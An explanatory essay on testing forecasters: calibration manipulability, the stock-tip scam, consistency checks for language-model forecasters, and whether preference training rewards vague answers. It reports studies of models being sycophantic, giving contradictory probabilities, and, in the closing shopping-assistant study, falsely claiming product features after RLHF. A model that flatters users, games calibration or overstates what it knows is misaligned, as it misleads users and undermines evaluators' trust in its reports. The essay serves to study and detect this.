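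In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to tests of almost any kind. The test must end after a finite number of outcomes and be likely to accept a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever they are. If it accepts such a forecaster at least 95 percent of the time, then an ignorant forecaster has a random strategy that passes at least 95 percent of the time on every possible sequence. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. A forecaster who knew the process behind the data could pass by reporting its probabilities, and the theorem implies that a single random strategy can pass whatever the process is.

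*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) calls a test manipulable if an ignorant forecaster can pass it in this way. Later proofs by the same two researchers and by Shmaya covered tests that may need infinitely many outcomes, provided the tests use only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. Calibration tests and many other standard tests meet this condition. Olszewski and Sandroni also show that a test is manipulable if every acceptance comes after finitely many outcomes, even if the test uses forecasts for situations that never arose.

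These theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test and has unlimited computing power. Choosing the test secretly at random doesn't help much, because a random mixture of tests that meet Sandroni's conditions also meets them. The most demanding assumption is that the test must accept the truth however strange the process is, so the tester can't dismiss any theory in advance.

Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate this with a contract in which Alice pays Bob for a theory and fines him if her test rejects it. Suppose the payment is 1, the fine is 10, and the test rejects a true theory 5 percent of the time. If Bob knows the truth, he expects 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 and accepts the contract. If he knows nothing but the test is manipulable, he can expect essentially the same amount whatever happens, so he also accepts. Alice therefore learns nothing from his willingness to be tested.

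### Demanding the whole theory in advance

One way to avoid this result is to make the forecaster submit, before any data arrive, a complete theory that gives a probability of rain after every possible history, including those that never occur. Dekel and Feinberg showed in 2006 that a test using the whole theory can be impossible to manipulate. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that even for a very simple theory and a very simple sequence of outcomes, nobody could tell whether this test rejects the theory.

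Their own test doesn't need the hypothesis. The tester first lists infinitely many sequences of outcomes so that every finite history is the beginning of at least one of them. The list could contain, for example, every sequence in which it rains on only finitely many days. The tester then draws a neighborhood around each listed sequence, made up of all other sequences that match it for a certain number of days. At strictness level *k*, the tester makes this number large enough that the theory gives the *i*th sequence's neighborhood a probability of at most 1/2^(*k*+*i*), so all the neighborhoods together have a probability of at most 1/2^*k*.

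The test rejects the theory if the actual sequence falls inside some neighborhood at every strictness level. A true theory has zero probability of being rejected, because 1/2^*k* shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. But for every theory, any finite history can continue in a way that would refute it. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that even if Bob picks his theory at random, there are sequences on which the test is certain to reject it.

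This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the sequences that expose Bob are numerous in a topological sense but not necessarily likely. If Bob can list finitely many processes that might generate the data, he can choose a theory that almost certainly passes under each of them. The basic test also needs infinitely many outcomes. A modified version rejects in finite time, with a small chance of rejecting the truth, but Foster and Vohra warn in their survey that the wait can be extremely long. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that their test is likely to reject an ignorant expert, and they do not recommend it.

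Other ways around the problem relax different assumptions. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test in which the outcomes can spell out a number followed by its factors. When a correct factorization appears, the test fails any forecaster who had not given it a high probability. An ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring numbers, which, according to the survey, probably can't be done efficiently. Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein instead restricted the theories that a forecaster may submit. The theories must be learnable from data, and the forecaster has to name a date by which it will know enough to make sharp long-run predictions. The drawback is that the tester may reject a true theory that doesn't fit the restriction.

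### Comparing two forecasters

A tester with two forecasters can ask which is better instead of whether either is right. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) multiply together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened. Each forecaster's rank is its product divided by the sum of both products.

Suppose it rains on 5 of 10 days, and one forecaster always says 60 percent while the other always says 10 percent. The products are 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.0008 and 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.000006, so the forecaster who said 60 percent gets a rank of 0.993. If the true chance of rain was 50 percent each day, both were wrong, but the one who was closer ranks much higher. The logarithm of the ratio between the products is the difference between the forecasters' total log scores, so this test in effect compares them on a proper score.

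Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved that if one of two forecasters knows the truth, a test based on this ratio identifies that forecaster unless the other's forecasts were close to the true ones. Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking calibration for each combination of forecasts, for instance on the days when one forecaster said 70 percent and the other said 40. If one forecaster knows the truth, that forecaster is sure to pass, and an ignorant one passes only under a topologically small set of processes.

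Both results require an informed forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that when neither forecaster knows the truth, both can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. If a forecaster knows exactly how its rival makes forecasts, the test is again a known one, so the earlier theorems apply. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's *On comparison of expert* (2017) constructs a test that never prefers the wrong forecaster when one of them is right, but must sometimes return no verdict.

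### Paying according to the outcome

Alice can offer experts a contract that only informed ones would want to accept, instead of testing them. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2016) propose paying each expert the amount by which their Brier score beats a rival's, plus a small bonus.

Suppose the bonus is 0.10 and an ignorant expert thinks the chance of rain could be either 20 or 80 percent. An informed expert expects at least 0.10, because no rival can have a better expected score. The ignorant expert's safest forecast is 50 percent. If the rival knows the true chance, the ignorant expert's score will be worse by 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 on average (adding the squared gaps for rain and no rain). The expected payment is then 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08, so an ignorant expert who decides by the worst case will refuse.

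This contract works even for a single event, but only if the ignorant expert fears that the rival is informed. Two ignorant experts who agree on a forecast will both collect the bonus. Alice also has to know roughly which forecasts the expert considers plausible, or she may set the bonus too high.

Charlatans are harder to screen out when there is no rival forecaster. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) show that if experts can't gather new information, any contract that every expert would accept is also acceptable to a charlatan, whatever the charlatan believes. But a contract can screen out charlatans if experts know how to find things out. In their contract, the forecaster receives a fixed payment, names the outcome he thinks least likely and pays a penalty if it occurs.

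In Whitmeyer and Zhang's example, there are two possible outcomes and two models of the world, and each model gives a different outcome a probability of 3/4. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct model three times out of four. If the expert starts out thinking the models equally likely, the study lowers the chance of paying the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8. With a payment of 36, a penalty of 80 and a study that costs 5 (figures chosen here for illustration), the expert expects to gain 36 − 30 − 5 = 1 and accepts the contract. A charlatan with the same beliefs can't run the study, so he expects 36 − 40 = −4 and refuses. A charlatan who is confident in one of the models would still accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert will fail to deter charlatans with some beliefs.

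### When calibration tolerates or rewards vagueness

Calibration tests have a problem even when the forecaster knows something. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) considers weather that has an 80 percent chance of staying the same from one day to the next. An expert who knows this can truthfully forecast an 80 percent chance of rain after a rainy day and 20 percent after a dry one. The paper compares these forecasts with two alternatives over ten days. The Brier scores in the last column are calculated from its figures.

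| Forecasts | Rain after the higher forecast | Rain after the lower forecast | Calibration test | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 80% or 20% | 4 of 5 days | 1 of 5 days | pass | 0.16 |
| Coarse: 60% or 40% | 3 of 5 days | 2 of 5 days | pass | 0.24 |
| Extreme: 100% or 0% | 4 of 5 days | 1 of 5 days | fail | 0.20 |

The coarse forecasts pass, although the expert could have made them more informative, while the extreme forecasts fail despite having a better Brier score.

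The expert can produce coarse forecasts by sometimes giving the same forecast on both kinds of day. On days with an 80 percent chance of rain, it says 60 percent two-thirds of the time and 40 percent otherwise, and on days with a 20 percent chance it does the reverse. It then rains on ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 20 = 60 percent of the days when the expert says 60. Jain and Perchet prove that in the long run a calibrated expert can make the truthful forecasts less precise in any way that keeps them correct on average, but can't make them more precise. The expert may have a reason to be less precise. In their example, a financial platform benefits from precise forecasts, which improve its reputation, but also from vague ones, which keep users on the site for longer.

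Over a small number of forecasts, blurring different probabilities into one can even lower the usual calibration error. Suppose two independent events have probabilities of 40 and 60 percent. If the forecaster reports those numbers, each is compared with a single outcome, and the calibration error averages 0.48. If it reports 50 percent for both, the error is zero when exactly one event happens and 0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.24. The expected Brier score gets slightly worse, rising from 0.24 to 0.25.

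Researchers call a calibration measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) observes that no known measure had this property, and proposes one that does. For forecasts made one after another, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) requires honesty to be the best strategy for every possible process, even compared with strategies designed for that process.

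A calibration measure can reward dishonest forecasts even if it is built from proper scoring rules, each of which rewards honesty. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows this for U-calibration, which takes a forecaster's worst result across all proper scoring rules. For some processes, the honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts, while the best strategy's error stays below a fixed limit. The subsampled smooth calibration error doesn't have this problem. Truthful measures remove a reason to blur forecasts, but they don't measure discrimination.

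### What an ignorant forecaster can't do

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) measure a forecaster's expertise by the part of the Brier score that reflects discrimination. A forecaster who knows nothing can guarantee only that the calibration error goes to zero. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who knows the pattern can give a 100 percent chance of rain on rainy days and 0 percent on dry days, while another always says 50 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25 respectively (Foster and Hart, 2023). The theorems therefore don't imply that an ignorant forecaster will match an informed one on a proper score.

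A method with no knowledge of the subject can improve an expert's forecasts. Suppose it has rained on only 70 percent of the days when an expert forecast a 90 percent chance of rain. A program with no model of the weather can announce 70 percent whenever the expert says 90, and update that figure as results come in. In the long run this removes the expert's calibration error and keeps the distinctions the expert drew between days, which supply all the knowledge in the new forecasts. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating".

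A proper score alone can't certify a forecaster either. An average Brier score of 0.24 is the best possible if the chance of rain is always 60 percent, but poor if the weather follows a pattern someone could have predicted. Foster and Vohra's survey concludes that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate a single forecaster against an unknown process.

The guarantees also need long sequences, with each outcome known before the next forecast. A central bank that meets eight times a year would take 125 years to produce the 1,000 outcomes in Hart's bound for a 10-point error. If a language model has to answer 1,000 questions in one batch, these methods can't work. If every event happens, the calibration error is 1 minus the model's average forecast, and if none happens, it is the average forecast. One of the two is at least 0.5, so no strategy can guarantee a low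 error. A model that is well calibrated on such a batch was either lucky or had information about the outcomes, though a rough estimate of how many of the events would happen could have been enough.

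## Predictions that differ by asker, by sample or by condition

A forecaster who knows nothing can also build a perfect record by telling different people different things. *Stock Scams and Pascal's Triangle* (2007) describes a well-known fraud in which a swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise and half that it will fall. The swindler then drops the 512 people who got the wrong prediction, splits the rest in half and repeats the trick with another share. After ten rounds, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row, and the swindler asks that person to pay for the next one.

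Every tip was falsifiable, and an acceptance table for any one of them would show nothing wrong. The swindler sent 2,046 tips, of which exactly 1,023 were right. But the last recipient saw only ten, all correct, and the chance of guessing ten in a row is 1 in 1,024. Together the tips are a forked prediction, because in every round half the recipients were certain to get the correct one.

The mathematician John Allen Paulos tells a version of the scam, summarized in Skepsis' *Letters from a clairvoyant*, in which 500 people have seen six correct tips. If they all pay $500 for a seventh, the swindler collects $250,000. Pun, Parsons and colleagues (2008) point out in *Predictions About the Prediction Scam* that the swindler doesn't need several rounds. An email can contain five predictions at once, so 32 versions cover every combination of results, and one reader in 32 gets a perfect message.

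### How a model can fork its predictions without intent

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Suppose a model cannot predict whether a share will rise, and 1,024 users each ask it once a day for ten days. If every answer is an independent coin toss, on average one user will see ten correct calls, as in the fraud. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one user will see this, and that user may well post about it.

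Models vary much less than this when they give numbers. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system built on GPT-5.4 five times on 50 Polymarket questions, and the standard deviation of the probabilities for each question averaged 4.1 percentage points. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96 percent of the variance lay between responses, not between repeated calls. But even small variation matters if users see only "yes" or "no". If a forecast averages 52 percent with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, roughly three runs in ten will fall below 50 and give users a "no".

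A model's answers can also cover both outcomes when the wording of a question changes. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions and their negations. The models changed their answers only 28.9 to 62.6 percent of the time. Otherwise they gave the same answer to both versions, so one of the two answers was bound to be correct.

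Sycophancy is worse than random variation because it gives each person the answer they already believe. If a model always agrees with the user, its record with that user will match the user's own, so someone who has guessed right ten times will have seen the model get all ten right.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested a similar pattern in moral judgments. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault, and presented each one from both sides. The model had to say whether the writer was at fault, without explaining its answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accessed through the developer API, cleared both parties in 82.3 percent of conflicts, although the forum's users had blamed one of them. On DeepSeek's chat website, the figure was 43.0 percent. ChatGPT-5.3, by contrast, cleared both parties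 more often on its website than through the API, by 24.2 percentage points.

Random sampling can't explain most of this, since three repeats on the websites gave the same result for 91.4 percent of the conflicts. However, the only way for a model to indicate that both sides had a point was to clear both, so some of these pairs may reflect leniency rather than flattery.

An evaluator can run the same test on a forecast by changing only the asker's opinion. Suppose a model puts the chance of a cut at 80 percent when the user expects a cut, a hold at 70 percent when the user expects a hold, and a raise at 30 percent when the user expects a raise. These probabilities add up to 180 percent, though only one of the outcomes can happen. Some change in the probabilities may be reasonable if the user's opinion is evidence. *BASIL* (2025) allows for this by asking for a probability with no opinion in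 the prompt, with a third party's opinion, and with the user's. The difference between the last two isolates the effect of the opinion being the user's own.

Telling a model to ignore personal details may not help. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 to make decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with the applicant's race and gender included or removed. The average gap between the two answers was 3.85 in log-odds. When they asked the model to answer as if it hadn't been given those details, the gap grew to 9.24. Showing the model a fresh copy's answer to the question without those details worked much better, both for these decisions and for sycophancy. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but an evaluator can remove the asker's opinion from a question for any model.

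### Checks that need no outcome

An evaluator can look for contradictions before the outcome is known by asking related questions in separate conversations. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, introduced the standard set of ten checks for language models that forecast, building on earlier work by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr. Five of them look like this for the central bank:

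| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | If a cut has 60%, "no cut" must have 40% |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get the same probability | "Will the bank cut?" and "Will the bank lower its rate?" |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | A half-point cut can't be likelier than a cut of any size |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | A 60% chance of a cut and a 50% chance that mortgage rates fall after one give 30% for both |
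| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | If high inflation has 40%, and a cut has 30% with it and 80% without it, a cut must have 60% |

The other five cover further combinations with "and", "or" and "given".

A forecaster who breaks these rules will lose money for certain if it bets at its own odds against someone who notices. Suppose it gives 70 percent to a cut and 70 percent to no cut. By its own numbers, 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the bank cuts, and also for one that pays $1 if the bank doesn't. A bettor sells it both tickets:

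| | If the bank cuts | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the two tickets | −$1.40 | −$1.40 |
| Payment from the winning ticket | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Forecaster's result | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can construct one exactly when the stated probabilities don't fit any single probability distribution.

The main metric that Paleka and colleagues use, the arbitrage metric, expresses the guaranteed loss in terms of the log score. If the forecaster changed both its 70s to 50s, its total log score would improve by ln(0.5/0.7) + ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.17 whether or not the bank cut. The metric is the largest improvement that someone can guarantee in this way. For a probability *p* for an event and *q* for its negation, it is

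violation = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at 0.01, which is about the value for forecasts of 50 and 60 percent. The same 10-point error produces a larger value near the extremes, such as 0.057 for forecasts of 89 and 1 percent. A second, frequentist metric compares the error with the noise expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by counting events in simulated worlds.

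Paleka and colleagues ran these checks on models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, mostly with 500 groups of questions per check. The questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles. Even o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check in more than half the groups.

All the questions had known answers, so the researchers could also compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. The table shows the correlations for the arbitrage metric. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate. For comparison, the last row uses each model's error rate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

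| Measure | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "And" check | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or" check | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check correlated best with accuracy, while the correlation for negation, the simplest check, was positive on one set and negative on the other. With the frequentist metric, the correlations for all ten checks were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. But the study covered few forecasters, and part of the correlation exists because stronger models tend to be better at both forecasting and passing the checks.

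### What later models score

More recent models still contradict themselves, though by very different amounts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about a stock's return on the next trading day. Each model gave probabilities for 14 related events in separate sessions, such as the return landing in a particular range or outside it. The researchers calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee per $1 ticket. The forecaster who says 70 percent twice loses 20 cents per ticket on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B lost an average of 0.2 cents, and Mistral Small 3.2 lost 19.9 cents. The other models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between.

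The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B almost stopped contradicting itself when it received all 14 questions at once, so an evaluator should ask them separately, as different users would. Irrelevant remarks made the same model less consistent. One of the worst was a user's comment that "my gut says the probability is around 70%", probably because it pulls the model towards 70% for both an event and its negation.

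Web search doesn't solve the problem either. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with search on ForecastBench, a set of questions from prediction markets and public datasets. On the negation check, the average squared error was 0.047, or a typical error of about 22 percentage points, as when a model gives 61 percent to both an event and its negation. When the probabilities of several outcomes should have added up to 100 percent, the typical error was about 47 points.

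Training a model to forecast can improve its results on some checks and worsen them on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) ran the checks from Paleka and colleagues before and after training Qwen3-8B on forecasting questions. Violations fell by 15 percent overall and by 75 percent on the "and" check, but rose by 46 percent on the negation check.

Repeating or rewording a question is not enough to find these contradictions. 95 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five repeats. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) asked models for the probability that a statement was true and, separately, that it was false. For every model, the sum of the two differed from 1 by more than the effect of rewording the question.

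### Consistency without knowledge

A forecaster can pass consistency checks without knowing anything. One that answers "50 percent" to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and it still answers 0.5. But a forecaster that always gives the baseline of 60, 35 and 5 percent, and works out every related probability from it, passes any check about the bank's decision. A forecaster that is certain of something absurd also passes, such as Andrews and Sarkar's example of one who is sure that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

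Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. Yuan and colleagues moved GPT-5.1's probabilities to the nearest consistent set, which removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. Another method, which used a language model without special training, also removed every violation but made the score 4.0 percent worse. The best method, a model trained to compare the reasoning behind the related forecasts, improved the score by 9.3 percent even though it left some contradictions in place. An exact check can therefore show that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, but not that the forecasts are accurate.

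### Forecasts with an escape clause

"The market will rise unless sentiment turns" and "The bank will cut unless conditions change" can both be judged correct whatever happens, because neither defines its condition. The evaluator can close this loophole by defining the condition and asking for a probability for every branch.

For example, the condition could be that a named survey of investors, due on March 20, finds more pessimists than optimists. The question could then be whether a named share index closes higher on March 31 than on March 20. The survey must not use share prices to measure sentiment, or a falling market could trigger the exception by itself. A model might fill in the tree like this:

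| Sentiment | Market | Chance of this sentiment | Chance of this market result, given the sentiment | Chance of the branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Rises | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Holds | Doesn't rise | 70% | 20% | 14% |
| Turns | Rises | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Turns | Doesn't rise | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |

The market rises in two branches, with a total probability of 63.5 percent. If the model's answer is "80 percent" when asked directly whether the market will rise, that answer contradicts its tree. Once the condition is defined, the original sentence is wrong in the second branch. With these figures as the baseline, the sentence's content is 0.14, compared with zero when the forecaster could decide afterwards what counted as a turn.

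The evaluator also needs the probability of the condition. Paleka and colleagues let a conditional question resolve to "None" if its condition isn't met, so a model could avoid being scored by attaching its forecasts to conditions that rarely occur. Scoring the whole tree prevents this, because one branch always comes true. The log score for that branch is the log score for the condition plus the log score for the market given the condition.

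In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models' direct answers matched their own probability trees. Each model gave its direct answer and the parts of its tree in separate conversations. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. The probability that the newspaper is careful is 25.8 percent. The correct chance of closure is 11.4 percent if it is careful and 37.4 percent if it is careless, so the overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

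GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its trees by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. In log-odds these gaps are 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.26 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which showed that Gemini's and GLM's equal averages had different causes. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. A larger part of Gemini's gaps remained under every wording.

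Large gaps were a useful warning of error. For every model, direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a gap of at most 0.1. But a gap doesn't show which number to keep, since the tree was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model.

### Keeping every answer on record

The stock-tip fraud works because no recipient sees all the tips. In a complete log, only half of them would be right. Evaluators can guard against the same kind of selection by choosing one answer per question before the outcome is known. This could be the first valid reply to a fixed prompt, or the median of five probabilities.

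The log should contain the question and its resolution criteria, the exact prompt, the model version and settings, the full reply and the time. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the log before the outcome lets outsiders check later that nobody has changed it. The evaluator should also keep every undesignated answer, including failed runs, and report how many there were. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) follows the central rule by freezing its predictions before scoring them.

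An evaluator who samples several answers without designating one to score can accidentally give a model credit whatever the outcome. If a model answers a yes-or-no question five times and gets credit when any answer is right, coin tosses will score about 97 percent (1 − 1/32). Requiring every run to succeed is much stricter. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a finding by Mehta that an agent's performance can fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when eight runs must be consistent. A fair summary gives the average over all runs and their spread. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each of its configurations 30 times, and the results overlapped so much that comparing one run of each could reverse the ranking.

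Scoring every answer also removes the benefit of telling people different things. If a model tells one person that the bank will certainly cut, another that it will certainly hold and a third that it will certainly raise, one answer gets a Brier score of 0 and the other two get 2, so the average is 1.33 whatever the bank does. Giving all three people the baseline forecast of 60, 35 and 5 percent has an expected score of 0.515.

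A single designated answer doesn't show what other users were told, so the evaluator should also have simulated users with different beliefs ask the same question, then log and score every answer. These tests should run on the product people use, because the Reddit test gave different results through the programming interface.

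## Whether training on human preferences rewards unfalsifiable wording

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may make models evasive by rewarding evasive answers. On this hypothesis, the people whose choices train the reward model reject answers in which they see an error. A vague answer gives them no error to see, so it should win some comparisons that a specific answer would lose.

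Whether preference training rewards unfalsifiable wording depends largely on what the raters can check. Suppose they compare "The bank will cut" with "The bank will respond to the data". They choose the definite forecast 60 percent of the time, unless they know it was wrong, in which case they choose it only 10 percent of the time. Before the meeting nobody can know, so they choose it 60 percent of the time. After the meeting, if the bank cuts at 60 percent of meetings, they choose it only 0.60 × 60 + 0.40 × 10 = 40 percent of the time, and so favor the unfalsifiable answer.

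Reward models usually express such preferences as scores, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A win rate of 60 percent corresponds to a reward lead of 0.41 points, and a win rate of 40 percent to a deficit of the same size. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found that a small amount of training increases sycophancy if the model's sycophantic answers get a higher average reward than its other answers. They didn't study vagueness, but the same reasoning should apply to it.

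In a common form of RLHF, training that worked perfectly would multiply the probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller β allows larger changes. In an invented example, 20 percent of a model's answers are vague and β is 0.5. If every vague answer scores 0.41 points above the rest, the vague share rises to 36 percent, and if every vague answer scores 0.41 points below, it falls to 10 percent. The same training method could therefore increase or reduce vagueness, depending on what raters knew when they chose.

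### Matched answers that differ in vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer vague answers. They used 100 questions about research on language processing, 78 of them from an existing collection. GPT-4o answered each question and rewrote its answer as a broad overview that mentioned many aspects without detail. It then rewrote the overview as a specific answer of about the same length. Because both versions were rewrites, side effects of rewriting are less likely to explain the result.

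Four reward models chose the vague version about 61 percent of the time. People chose it much less often, though the paper shows their rate only in a chart. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people, and the answer full of jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for people.

The reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters in more than half of the vagueness pairs, about as often as random choices would have. Three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favored vague answers more than people did.

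The human raters were three of the researchers, because the questions required expertise. They agreed more often on vagueness than on any other feature, but they knew what the study was about and may have been harder on vague answers than ordinary raters would.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may favor vagueness because vague statements are harder to falsify and so are penalized less in the training data. They did not test this explanation, and some of their results count against it. If raters had been rewarding vagueness, it should have shown up in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, people favored lists and, slightly, jargon. But the correlation between vagueness and their choices was about the same as in the test pairs, where people liked vague answers much less than the models did.

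Part of the reward models' apparent preference for vagueness may instead be a preference for lists, which often accompany vague answers. In the paper's main example, the vague answer goes through eight labelled points, whereas the specific one is ordinary prose. In a separate test, the reward models preferred answers with a list-like structure 89.5 percent of the time.

A broad overview can also be falsifiable. "Researchers have studied this with many datasets" is vague, but it would be wrong if they had used only one. The experiment shows that reward models can give higher scores to broad answers than to in-depth ones, but it doesn't show that they give higher scores to unfalsifiable answers.

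### Why open hedging is punished

Even if reward models give vague answers higher scores, they may not do the same for hedged ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities, with replies that consisted only of an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

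Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these averages imply that a plain opening would beat a hedged one 99.7 percent of the time. The people whose choices trained the reward model had a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of the texts they rejected and 4.47 percent of those they chose. The reward model seems to have turned a slight dislike of hedges into a strong one, although it was scoring opening phrases with no answer after them, which is unusual input.

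*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues more broadly, without new data, that raters reward confidence and penalize admissions of uncertainty, so models learn to assert things by default. Zhou and colleagues' data only partly support this, because their raters also slightly preferred plain statements to ones with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain".

Reward models can favor vagueness and still punish hedging, because the two are different properties of an answer:

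| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | "The bank will cut" | "The bank will act to support stability" |
| Hedged | "I think the bank will cut, but I'm not sure" | "I think the bank may act to support stability, but I'm not sure" |

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two columns, and Zhou and colleagues compared the rows. Together, their results suggest that the top-right answer could score well, since it is broad and expresses no doubt. But neither study scored all four kinds of answer with the same reward model, so this is a prediction.

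Users may also think such an answer is more definite than it is. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, people relied on plain answers nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. When an answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90 percent of the time. A model that replaces "I'm not sure" with a vague claim therefore removes the words that would have made users check.

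A reward model's tendency to penalize hedging can change with training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained to prefer politer answers, which happened to contain 37 percent more hedges than the alternatives. The correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 afterwards. The researchers had not set out to reward hedging, so developers can introduce such a preference by accident.

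People can also disagree about whether a non-committal answer is good. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The model replied that it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character requires looking at their statements and actions over time. This reply received scores of 87 and 54, and the paper explains that one could reasonably call it balanced or evasive. On a question of values like this one, what a reward model learns may depend mostly on which of these views its raters happened to take.

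### A shopping assistant that stopped admitting ignorance

Liang and colleagues examined what models wrote before and after RLHF. In their simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a microwave with a quick-start button. The customer can see the prices of three products, and the assistant also has information about their features. The researchers varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked the feature, or couldn't tell from the listing.

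They compared versions of Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often each version told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature, and how often it left the matter open:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Left it open, before | Left it open, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
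| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

When it was unknown whether a product had a feature, the assistant usually admitted this before training but usually claimed that the product had it afterward. In one example, the trained assistant told a customer that all three microwaves had a quick-start button, although one listing didn't say. This claim is easily falsifiable because the customer can check it by opening the box. Llama-2-7b, an older and smaller model, changed in much the same way.

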